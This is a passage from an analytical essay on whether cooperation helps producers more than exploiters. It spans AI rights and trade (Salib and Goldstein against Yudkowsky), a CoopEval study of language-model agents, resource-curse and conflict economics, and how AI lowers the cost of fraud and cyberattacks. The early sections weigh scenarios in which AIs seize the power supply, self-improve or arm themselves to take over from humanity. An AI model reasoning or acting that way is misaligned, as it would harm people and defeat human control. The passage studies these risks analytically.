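Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side has reason to trade only if it expects the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If continued trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only while the chance of being attacked is below one half. If it is worth 5,100, attacking first becomes better once that chance rises above one in eleven. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, because giving up control over systems that humans could still dominate is a sacrifice that signals good faith.

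There is evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have historically traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these cases could have taken over the other's work at a lower cost, which is what people fear AI could do.

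### What comparative advantage does and doesn't protect

Salib and Goldstein reply to this fear with the theory of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but this would cost her $500 in lost work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant needs a full hour. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its machines, because using its chips to control robots would take them away from more valuable work.

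In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky thinks people misuse the theory of comparative advantage when they use it to argue that a stronger party will keep trading with a weaker one. He gives an example in which one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another. Trade lets the more productive country meet its needs with 25 hours of labour instead of 26, and the less productive one with 45 instead of 50. But if the more productive country could save five hours by taking the other's land, it would gain more from doing so than from trade, which saves it only one. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that both countries go on existing and keep what they have.

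Yudkowsky's historical examples are horses, which owners sent to the glue factory when their work no longer paid for their hay, and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land. A superintelligent AI that wanted the Sun's energy would likewise compare what people could make with their share of sunlight to what it could make with the same sunlight. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky doesn't think this would protect people, since a very rich man doesn't give a stranger 77 dollars merely because he would hardly miss it.

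In the terms of the earlier table, Salib and Goldstein compare trade with an attack in which an AI loses a lot to gain a limited stock of goods, while Yudkowsky compares it with a seizure in which the AI loses little and gains a stream of income. They disagree less than this suggests. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade fails if AIs are short of something people also need to live. An AI short of energy, for example, would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They think a more capable AI might end this shortage by building fusion reactors, and the scarce resource would then be chips, which people don't need to survive. They also accept that legal rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing. Their proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, and Yudkowsky's objection is about far more powerful ones.

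The two cases are connected because moderate systems may become stronger. An AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or improve itself until it no longer needed to trade. Giving it rights would then have postponed the conflict and made it worse. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would punish attempts to gain dangerous power. They also suggest a mechanism that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, so that AIs would lose more by attempting a seizure. If humans saw that these measures were going to fail, they would be in country A's position, with a reason to attack while they still could.

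Later writers have argued both sides. The forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* supports Yudkowsky's reading of the theory. Another, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes letting AIs that ask for autonomy own themselves and make contracts, though it concedes that this looks risky. The company blog RNWY reports a different reply from a writer named Assadi. If no single AI could take over alone, several would have to dispossess people together, and each would then have to wonder whether it would be next. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them. The fear of being next is a real reason not to seize property, but it may be a weak one if the AIs can distinguish between humans and their own allies. European settlers took land from Native Americans for centuries while generally respecting property rights among themselves.

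### Contracts and what they need

If future gains are too small to prevent betrayal, a binding agreement can reduce what the betrayer gets to keep. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents. Six language models, most of them from 2025, played four games in which each player is tempted to act against the common interest, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every possible combination.

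In the contract version, each player proposed payments that depended on what the players did. For example, a player who defected on a cooperating partner might have to pay her 2. The defector would then keep 1 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. The players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it. In other versions, the players met repeatedly, changed partners and saw each new partner's past behaviour, or could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan.

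The results below are average payoffs on a scale where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation where more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no further arrangement | 7% | 2% |
| Changing partners with known records | 23–32% | not tested |
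| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The repeated games had a 0.8 chance of continuing after each round. The threshold for this Prisoner's Dilemma is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5, so cooperation should have been possible. In further tests, changing the chance to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference, as one would expect, since both are also above the threshold. None of the games offered a prize for betrayal so large that repetition could not, in theory, sustain cooperation.

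Contracts increased the total, but some models got more of it than others. When all six models were equally common, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 per cent on this scale, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent, partly because it was too nice to players who defected, according to Tewolde and colleagues.

The software also enforced the contracts perfectly, because it detected every move and transferred the points automatically. Outside such a game, someone has to notice the breach, prove who committed it and collect the payment. The person who broke the agreement must also have enough to pay. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 201, a defector gets 198 points more than she would by cooperating, so a penalty smaller than that would not stop her.

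One solution is for each player to deposit 200 with a third party, who gives it to the partner if the depositor defects. But a third party holding deposits for 100 pairs could run away with 40,000. At a discount factor of 0.95, she would need to earn 2,000 per round to prefer staying honest. The 100 pairs together gain only 400 per round from cooperating, so they could not afford to pay her that much. Somebody else must therefore be able to punish her, which in most countries is a court backed by the police.

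Partners can also reduce the temptation to betray each other by dividing a large deal into many small ones, as Salib and Goldstein propose for trade with AIs. A buyer who receives goods worth 200 before paying can gain 200 by disappearing. If the seller sends the goods in 100 deliveries and waits for payment after each one, the buyer can gain only 2 by disappearing, and loses the remaining deliveries. But dividing the deal doesn't reduce the temptation to seize the seller's whole business, or the courts that protect it, because that prize stays just as large after every delivery.

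## When there is more wealth to take, who gains more, producers or predators?

Exploiters can take no more than their victims have, but successful cooperation raises that limit. Suppose 100 villagers need one unit of food each to survive, and they harvest 110. A ruler who wants them all alive next year can take at most 10. If they learn to farm together and harvest 200, he can take up to 100. An 82 per cent increase in the harvest has raised the most he can take tenfold.

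Whether a predator gets the harvest depends on what protects it and on what his potential helpers could earn by honest work. Economists have evidence on both points from places where oil, diamonds or a change in the price of a crop suddenly meant there was more to take.

### Producing or grabbing

Among countries rich in natural resources, Nigeria, Zambia and Venezuela grew slowly in the late twentieth century, while Botswana, Norway and Australia did well. To explain the difference, *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) uses a model in which each entrepreneur either runs a firm or becomes a grabber, who works full time at taking the country's resource income. Grabbers cannot take the profits that firms make from production.

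The quality of a country's institutions is a number, λ, which is the amount of resource income a producer gets for every unit that a grabber gets. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything. If λ is 1, producers and grabbers get equal shares, so nobody gains by giving up production. With resource income R, the two incomes are:

- grabber: R / (number of grabbers + λ × number of producers)
- producer: profit from production + λ × a grabber's income

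As in the same economists' *Predator or prey?*, firms are one another's customers, so each earns more when there are more of them.

In an invented example, a country has ten entrepreneurs, and each firm's profit is 5 plus half the number of producers. Without resources, all ten produce and earn 10 each, or 100 in total. Now the country discovers resources worth 18 a year, and λ is 0. A single grabber would get all 18, so others join in until grabbing and producing pay the same, with two grabbers and eight producers earning 9 each. Total income is then 90, so the discovery has made the country poorer.

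If the resources are worth 32 instead, there are four grabbers and six producers, and everyone earns 8. The country has 14 more in resources than in the previous case but 24 less in production. The two entrepreneurs who switched from producing to grabbing account for 18 of that loss, and the six remaining producers each earn 1 less because they have fewer customers. Without this last effect, grabbing would waste the resources but do no further harm. If a firm's profit were always 10, entrepreneurs would switch to grabbing until grabbers also earned 10, and total income would stay at 100 however much the country found.

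The next table gives the entrepreneurs' total income at three levels of institutional quality. Some of the figures are approximate because the model allows fractions of an entrepreneur.

| Resource income | Grabbers take everything (λ = 0) | Producers get a fifth of a grabber's share (λ = 0.2) | Equal shares (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 18 | 90 | 118 | 118 |
| 32 | 80 | 120 | 132 |
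| 42 | 70 | 111 | 142 |

In the last column, everyone keeps producing and the country gains the full value of its resources. In the middle column, it does so only up to a point. With resources of 18, a lone grabber would get about 6, much less than the 11.8 that he earns as a producer. But once resource income passes 25, some entrepreneurs switch to grabbing, and further discoveries make the country poorer. In general, everyone produces as long as λ is at least

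R / (R + total profit when everyone produces).

This threshold rises from 0.15 for resources of 18 to 0.24 for resources of 32, so institutions have to be better when there is more to take.

Grabbers never end up richer than producers in this model, because anyone can change occupation. Even grabbers benefit from better institutions. With resources of 32, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 raises everyone's income from 8 to about 12, since most grabbers go back to production. Having more entrepreneurs also helps. If λ is 0 and two more arrive, the number of producers rises from six to about eight and a half, while the number of grabbers falls from four to about three and a half. When people can switch freely, an advantage for one side draws more people to it instead of making them richer than the other side.

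### A test across 87 countries

Mehlum and colleagues tested the model on the growth of 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They measured resources by primary exports, such as minerals and crops, as a share of national income in 1970. Their index of institutional quality runs from 0 to 1 and averages five ratings: the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk of the government repudiating contracts. They also controlled for each country's initial income, investment and openness to trade.

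The crucial quantity is an interaction term, which shows how far the effect of resources depends on institutions. It came out at 15.40, with a probability of about 2 per cent that chance alone would produce a value so far from zero. The estimated effect of resources on yearly growth, in percentage points, is

−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

For a country halfway up the index of institutional quality, raising primary exports by a tenth of national income goes with about 0.66 percentage points less growth a year, which over 25 years leaves income roughly 15 per cent lower. Above a score of 0.93, higher primary exports go with faster growth. Only 15 of the 87 countries scored above 0.93, including the United States, Canada, Norway and Australia.

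The evidence that resources hurt countries with weak institutions is better than the evidence that they help countries with strong ones. Even at a perfect institutional score of 1, resources worth the same tenth of national income add only 0.1 percentage points to growth. When the three economists left out African countries, the interaction term between resources and institutions fell to 11.01 and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. In that sample, the effect of resources on growth turned from negative to positive only at a score of 0.99.

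A further result supports their explanation. If grabbing is the problem, minerals should do more harm than farmland, which is harder to loot. When resources were measured by mineral production, the direct harm and the influence of institutions were both larger, and the effect changed sign at an institutional quality score of about 0.60.

Growth may also improve institutions, which would make institutions look more important than they are. Mehlum and colleagues point to later work that used latitude and the share of people speaking a European language to isolate differences in institutions that growth did not cause. The interaction remained strong. With the death rate among early European settlers as the measure, the sample was smaller and some estimates were no longer statistically significant.

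### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Comparisons within one country avoid many of these difficulties because every district has the same national laws. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied the war in Colombia between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They followed 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the price of coffee or oil changed, they compared the change in violence in places that produced a lot of that commodity with the change in places that produced little or none.

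Prices had to move for reasons unrelated to the war. This was easy to assume for oil, since Colombia supplied less than 1 per cent of world exports. But it was the second largest exporter of coffee, so fighting there could raise the price. Dube and Vargas used only the price changes they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They also used rainfall and temperature to predict where coffee would grow, in case the violence affected where farmers planted it.

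Between 1997 and 2003 the coffee price fell by about half, and between 1998 and 2005 the oil price nearly quadrupled. The two economists give these changes as 68 and 137 per cent, which are differences in logarithms. The table shows the estimated effects on an average coffee or oil municipality, compared with places that produced none.

| | Guerrilla attacks | Paramilitary attacks | Clashes | Casualties |
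|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the coffee price | +18% | +31% | +22% | +14% |
| Rise in the oil price | no clear effect | +14% | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The fall in the coffee price led to about 1,000 additional casualties in the coffee areas over seven years. Violence thus rose when coffee brought in less wealth, and also when oil brought in more.

Dube and Vargas explain this with two opposing forces. The opportunity cost effect is that better wages make people less willing to give up honest work for fighting. The rapacity effect is that richer targets make fighting more rewarding. Coffee takes a lot of labour, so its price strongly affects wages. Oil employs few people, but foreign oil companies pay royalties, part of which goes to the municipality.

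Suppose a district has 50 workers who earn 10 each and an oil field that brings in 400, for a total income of 900. Each raider steals a hundredth of that total, or 9, so raiding pays slightly less than work.

| | Worker earns | District's income | Raider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| Wages double | 20 | 1,400 | 14 |
| Oil income doubles | 10 | 1,300 | 13 |

There is more to steal in both of the lower rows. When wages double, a worker gains 10 and a raider only 5, so raiding becomes less attractive relative to work. When oil income doubles, a raider gains 4 and a worker gains nothing, and raiding now pays better than work. Cooperators therefore gain more than exploiters in the first case but not in the second, because workers receive the extra wages but none of the extra oil income.

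The evidence from Colombia fits both forces. When the coffee price fell by 1 per cent, hourly wages in the average coffee municipality fell by about 0.56 per cent relative to other places, and hours worked fell by about 0.43 per cent. The wage estimate is imprecise, but the one for hours is firmer. Higher oil prices had no clear effect on wages or hours, but they raised municipal revenue, and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and community leaders in oil areas. In an earlier draft of *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) describe how mayors of six oil municipalities gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets. They also cite reports that paramilitaries paid regular wages above the legal minimum, so a farm labourer could treat joining them as a change of job.

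The evidence gave less support to other explanations. Farmers might have replaced coffee with coca, which armed groups fight over, but satellite images showed no additional coca planting in coffee areas. Local governments might have hired paramilitaries to guard the oil, but massacres by paramilitaries also increased, which one would not expect from guards. The pattern also extended beyond coffee and oil, with sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco resembling coffee, and coal and gold resembling oil.

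### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) identified 46 suitable studies of natural experiments of this kind from around the world and pooled the 37 whose results they could put on a common scale. They found no overall effect of commodity prices on conflict, but the effect depended on the commodity. Higher farm prices reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil and gas increased it, as did higher prices for minerals that people can dig up by hand, such as diamonds in river beds. The prices of minerals that need large commercial mines made no clear difference.

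According to Blair and colleagues, the average effect for farm products implies that the 190 per cent rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 reduced attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55 per cent. But with a method that allows for differences between farm products, the estimate for agriculture was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. In one of the studies, higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit but not where small farms did. We would expect this from the opportunity cost effect if less of a plantation's income reaches people who might otherwise fight.

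Until recently, full-scale civil wars seemed to be an exception, because farm prices had no clear effect on whether they broke out. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, traced this result to researchers' use of price indices in which the weight of each export changed over time. If a coming war disrupts the coffee harvest, coffee's weight changes as well, and the index no longer measures prices alone. Using fixed weights and data for 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone found that a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices made a civil war about 30 per cent less likely to begin.

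### When more predators make predation pay better

In most of the models so far, exploiters gain less as their numbers grow, as scroungers in a flock do. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* (1993) that rent seeking can instead have increasing returns, so that it becomes more attractive as more people do it.

For example, suppose the police in a town can catch only five thieves a year, however many there are. A thief takes 20 and loses 30 if caught, while honest work pays 10. Ten people in the town steal whatever the risk. Each has an even chance of being caught and expects to gain only 5, so nobody else is tempted to join them. But if 100 people steal, each has a one-in-twenty chance of being caught and expects to gain 18.5. Theft pays better than work only when there are more than 15 thieves.

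A temporary windfall can push a town past that point. Suppose a boom raises a thief's takings to 35. Even with ten thieves, each now expects 20, so others join. When the boom ends and takings return to 20, theft still pays better than work if more than 15 people are stealing by then, so the additional thieves remain. This is what the economists Schwab and Werker mean when they call rents self-sustaining in their summary of the argument. They add that rent seeking slows growth further because it works against innovation.

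Increasing returns can also arise when predation becomes less profitable, provided that honest work suffers more. If each additional bandit on a road costs every trader 2 and every other bandit 1, both occupations get worse, but more traders will want to become bandits. In either case the process has to stop eventually, because thieves who far outnumber their victims will have little to take. But before then, a population can settle at a level of predation that leaves everyone poorer.

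### Windfalls are not skills

Oil makes a country richer without making anyone better at working together or at stealing. A cooperative skill may make people better at both. In the model of producers and grabbers, everyone earned 8 in the country with resources of 32 and no protection for producers. If a new skill adds 2 to each firm's profit there and does nothing for grabbers, everyone's income rises to about 10.5 and the number of grabbers falls from four to about three. More oil would have the opposite effect.

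Now suppose λ was 0.2 before the skill arrived, so everyone earned about 12, and the same skill also helps grabbers get round the law, which reduces λ to 0. Producers and grabbers again end up earning about 10.5 each, but this time both have lost income. A skill that helps people design and enforce fair rules would raise λ and so have the opposite effect. The evidence from the 87 countries and the Colombian municipalities doesn't cover such changes, because the amount to take varied there, not people's skill at taking it.

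With skills, too, it matters who receives the new wealth. A skill that raises the incomes of people who might otherwise turn to predation resembles a rise in the price of coffee. A skill whose proceeds build up in a bank account, a warehouse or a public treasury is closer to a rise in the price of oil. Many skills do some of each. The sizes of the effects are specific to particular wars and crops, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages elsewhere.

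Wealth that people create can attract predators too. In the growth model of *Rent Seeking, Corruption and Growth*, entrepreneurs can produce goods but also engage in theft, fraud, lobbying and similar activities. Higher returns to capital can reduce welfare by encouraging more of these activities. But in *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy and colleagues list market size and the contracts under which people are paid among the factors that determine which occupation attracts the most able people. Better cooperation between strangers enlarges markets, so it may draw some talent away from predation even as it gives predators more to take.

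### The long historical record

In their historical argument for cooperative skill, Dafoe and his co-authors treat the growth of states as a continuation of the "major transitions" in evolution. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave that name in 1995 to a series of changes in which units that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as parts of something larger. Genes joined to form chromosomes. Bacteria living inside other cells became mitochondria, which supply those cells with energy. Single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies.

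The biological cases suggest that cooperation succeeded where exploitation had become difficult. Nearly all of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg and so have almost the same genes. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the whole animal reproduces. Cancer cells do multiply at the expense of other cells, but they normally die with the body. People in a state, by contrast, can prosper and raise children by exploiting their neighbours. Exploiters also persisted after the biological transitions. Large bodies provide parasites with plenty of food, and parasites have adapted to almost every kind of animal.

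We also mainly see the attempts that succeeded. Suppose villages form 100 alliances. Ten of them last, and each gains 50. Members betray the other 90, which break up and lose 10 each. The alliances have a net loss of 400, but a historian who knows only about the ten survivors would count a gain of 500. The survivors prove that large-scale cooperation can last in a world with exploiters, but we can't learn from them alone how often it fails or how much is lost when it does.

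War is another possible explanation for the growth of states. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, reviewed the theory that complex hierarchies arose from conflict between groups. They and their colleagues then tested the theory directly in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie et al., 2013), by simulating Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map of squares 100 kilometres wide.

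Every farming square began as an independent society. Each could acquire ultrasocial traits, which are costly norms and institutions that hold large groups together, such as trust between ethnic groups or government by professional officials. A society could lose these traits much more easily than it gained them. Societies attacked their neighbours, and those with more land and more ultrasocial traits were more likely to win, though mountains made defence easier. The losers might take on the winner's traits, especially if military technology was advanced. Military technology represented chariots and cavalry, and spread outwards from the grasslands where nomads rode horses.

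The researchers compared the results with historical maps, at 100-year intervals, of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed, but only 16 per cent without the spread of military technology. The 65 per cent figure depends on favourable settings, though a broad range of other settings still gave about 50 per cent or more. The comparison used 7,941 data points, but these were not independent, because neighbouring squares usually belonged to the same state.

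The most awkward feature of the simulation for the positive-sum argument is that cooperation creates no wealth. The number of squares is fixed, so a society can gain squares only by taking them from another. Large cooperative societies still spread, because cooperation within a group makes it better at conquering others. We could therefore expect societies to grow ever larger through history even if cooperation had produced no surplus.

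But Turchin and colleagues modelled only competition through war, so they did not test war against trade. Horses carried merchants as well as soldiers, so being near the grasslands may have helped both trade and war. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) later compared several explanations statistically and found that how long a region had farmed and how far it was from the grasslands helped predict large societies. A long history of farming could have helped by producing more food for people to share, for soldiers to eat or for rulers to tax.

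Larger societies also extracted wealth on a larger scale. Conquerors collected tribute from whole provinces, as stationary bandits did from their villages. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, traders forced more than 12 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. That trade depended on close cooperation among the people who profited from it, through partnerships, credit and insurance. People used the same skills for production and predation, often within the same merchant house.

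The last two centuries give the argument better support. Since 1800, average global life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to more than 70. Transfers between people could not have achieved that. It required cooperation on a very large scale in science, trade and public health. This is good evidence that humanity as a whole has gained from cooperating, but an average over everyone doesn't show whether social skill brought more to those who used it to produce or to those who used it to take.

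## What changes when one exploiter can reach very many victims?

Conquerors and slave traders needed soldiers, ships and years to reach more victims, but a fraudster with a computer can approach a million people in an afternoon. An honest partnership still takes time, because the partners have to agree on terms, do the work and deliver it. In the random-meeting model, cooperators and exploiters met others at the same rate, so the model left out this difference.

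### Adding reach to the model

Let n be an exploiter's reach, meaning the number of agents it can approach in the time a cooperator completes one partnership. As before, a fraction p of agents cooperate, and a new skill adds g to what each of two partners earns. An exploiter takes a share k of that new wealth from every cooperator it approaches. The gains from the skill are then:

- cooperator: pg − n(1 − p)kg
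- exploiter: npkg

Of the n agents an exploiter approaches, np are cooperators, and each loses kg. If exploiters spread their approaches evenly, each cooperator receives n(1 − p) of them. Adding n(1 − p)kg to both gains leaves pg for the cooperator and nkg for the exploiter, so cooperators gain more only when

nk < p.

The table shows the result when nine in ten agents cooperate, exploiters take a tenth of the new wealth and g is 5.

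| Reach (n) | nk | Cooperator gains | Exploiter gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.45 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Raising reach from 1 to 10 lowers each cooperator's gain by only 0.45 but raises each exploiter's by 4.05, because there are nine cooperators for every exploiter. The average gain across the population is 4.05 in every row, so the net-benefit claim still holds, but the comparative claim fails.

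The gap between what an exploiter and a cooperator gain from the skill widens when exploiters are rare and each can reach many victims. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 is an exploiter, but each exploiter can approach 1,000 others. A cooperator then gains about 4.5 from the skill and an exploiter about 500. Cooperators would still vote to spread the skill, even though it makes fraud very profitable.

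An exploiter still can't take more from a victim than that victim has, but its total income is now limited by the combined holdings of everyone it can reach. A fraudster can get 200,000 euros by taking 20 euros from each of 10,000 people instead of finding one pensioner with that much in the bank. Few people who lose 20 euros will spend a day pursuing the thief. Victims can still run out if many exploiters can each reach a large number of people. With n at 100 in the table's population, each cooperator would receive ten approaches per partnership, and there would soon be little left to take.

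Cooperators can also extend their reach. Since n is the number of approaches an exploiter makes in the time one partnership takes, it falls when partnerships become quicker. If software lets cooperators complete two partnerships in the time an exploiter makes ten approaches, n falls from 10 to 5. Over those ten approaches, cooperators gain 8.5 and exploiters gain 4.5.

### What an attempt costs

The model treats approaching a victim as free, but if it were, almost everyone with an email address would be losing money to fraud. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley tried to explain why this doesn't happen. He pointed out that close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic security, yet only a small fraction appeared to become victims each year.

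His explanation starts from the difference between scalable and targeted attacks. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* gives the example of bulk email, where sending 10 million messages costs hardly more than sending 5 million once the equipment is in place. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so the attacker reaches far fewer people and has to choose richer ones to compensate. That works only if a few people hold most of the wealth and the attacker can identify them.

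Florêncio and Herley (2011) emphasise in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attacker who approaches everyone must also make a profit on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than they are worth. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) concludes that ordinary internet users don't need protection against every technically possible attack, because many could never be profitable. That conclusion depends on what attacks cost, and an attack that was too expensive in 2011 may become profitable once the effort per person falls.

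Most of that effort goes to people who never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls them false positives, a term usually used for a detector's false alarms. According to StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a statistician's summary of the paper, the largest cost is dealing with people who answer the first message but later realise it is a scam. Herley uses this to explain why so many fraudulent emails tell a story that most readers recognise at once. Sceptics don't answer, so the fraudster doesn't spend time talking to them.

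Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data showing which messages succeed. Beginners with little money may be using an old, cheap format that seldom works. The objection to his account of the emails is fair, but under either explanation, time spent on people who don't pay limits how many people a fraudster can profitably approach.

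### How cheaper conversations create more victims

Suppose a fraudster can write to three groups of people. Sending the messages costs almost nothing, but each conversation with someone who answers costs 20 euros in labour. Each victim pays 2,000 euros. The fraudster can't tell in advance who will pay, so a group is worth approaching only if more than one in 100 of those who answer will pay.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
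|---|---|---|---|
| People who answer | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| People who pay | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Takings | 60,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Profit at 20 euros per conversation | 40,000 | −100,000 | −1,900,000 |
| Profit at 2 euros | 58,000 | 80,000 | −100,000 |
| Profit at 20 cents | 59,800 | 98,000 | 80,000 |

When each conversation costs 20 euros, the fraudster approaches only group A and finds 30 victims. Group B contains 50 people who would pay, but the 9,950 who would waste the fraudster's time protect them. At 2 euros, group B becomes profitable too, raising the number of victims to 80. At 20 cents, all three groups are worth approaching and there are 130 victims. The fraudster spends about the same on conversations in each case, between 20,000 and 22,200 euros, but total profit rises from 40,000 to 237,800 euros.

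Understanding people better has much the same effect as cheaper labour. If the fraudster could rule out nine tenths of group B's non-payers before talking to them, the remaining conversations would cost 20,900 euros even at the old price. Group B would then yield a profit of 79,100 euros, almost as much as when conversations cost 2 euros each. An honest seller could use the same skill to avoid bothering people who don't want the product.

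Exploiters' takings grow more slowly than their reach, because the additional people are less likely to pay. Between the first case and the last, the number of conversations rises 111-fold, but average takings per conversation fall from 60 euros to about 2.30 euros, so total takings rise only about fourfold. In the model, k falls as n rises, and the comparison depends on their product.

The people who answer but don't pay also lose time, which the model leaves out. In the last case there are 110,870 of them. If each spends ten minutes on the fraudster, and an hour of their time is worth 20 euros, together they lose about 370,000 euros, more than the 260,000 the fraudster takes.

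Bulk email made it easy to send the first message to many people, but a person still had to write the replies. An AI system that holds the conversation could reduce that work too. It could also make some targeted attacks possible on a large scale. These attacks used to take so much work per victim that people who were not visibly rich were not worth the effort, but an AI system could do that work.

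### Fraud and cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

Americans reported losing 20.877 billion dollars to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's summary of the FBI's annual figures, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud accounted for 17.7 billion dollars of this. The FBI received more than a million complaints, up from 288,000 in 2015, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

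Most of the money came from larger thefts. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, lists investment fraud as the costliest type, with losses of 8.6 billion dollars across 72,984 complaints, or about 118,000 dollars each. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pretend to be someone the victim trusts, produced the most complaints but are not among the ten costliest types. Persuading a person to hand over 118,000 dollars probably takes many conversations, so cheaper conversation could matter most for investment fraud.

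People aged 60 and over reported the largest losses, at 7.7 billion dollars, about 60 per cent more than in 2024, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. People in their thirties and forties reported 4.6 billion. We would expect this difference if fraudsters mainly take savings rather than current income.

Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that the true total for 2025 was 148.2 billion dollars, about seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The federation based its estimate on the FBI's data, so its similar growth rate of 25.8 per cent is not independent evidence that fraud is increasing.

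The FBI counted crimes involving AI separately for the first time in 2025. More than 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of 893 million dollars, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 4 per cent of all reported losses. The FBI warns that the true figure could be higher, and victims often can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. But some of these frauds would have happened without AI. The figures also don't include what each attempt cost the fraudster, and Herley's analysis suggests that AI's main effect would be on that cost.

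The evidence about the cost of breaking into computer systems is more direct. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. But they exploit familiar weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new abilities. In the model's terms, attackers' reach has grown while their means of taking have stayed much the same.

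The NCSC added that established good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the agents' activity is currently easy to detect. But David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The agency's next statement had a more urgent headline, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

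### Defence at scale

Defenders can reach millions of people too. A programmer who repairs a flaw protects everyone who installs the repair, and distributing another copy costs almost nothing. Microsoft's July 2026 update dealt with a record 622 flaws, three times the previous record of 206, set a month earlier (CyberScoop, 2026). The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Its maintainers repaired more than 1,000 flaws in a single month, according to the NCSC's chief executive, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

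Warnings spread in a similar way. The security company CrowdSec runs a network of 500,000 servers that share the addresses of their attackers. CrowdSec reports more than 40 million such signals a day in *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026). Shared filters for fraudulent email use the same principle.

One early report can protect most of an attacker's targets if the warning spreads quickly and people act on it. Suppose an attacker plans to try the same trick on 10,000 people, and one person in 100 recognises and reports it. On average, the first report comes at the hundredth approach. If a warning then protected everyone else immediately, the attacker would have reached only about 100 people, however many it had planned to approach. If only half of the others received the warning and acted on it, about 5,050 people would be exposed. Warnings are also less useful if AI makes each attempt different,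 because a filter that blocks one attempt may not recognise the next.

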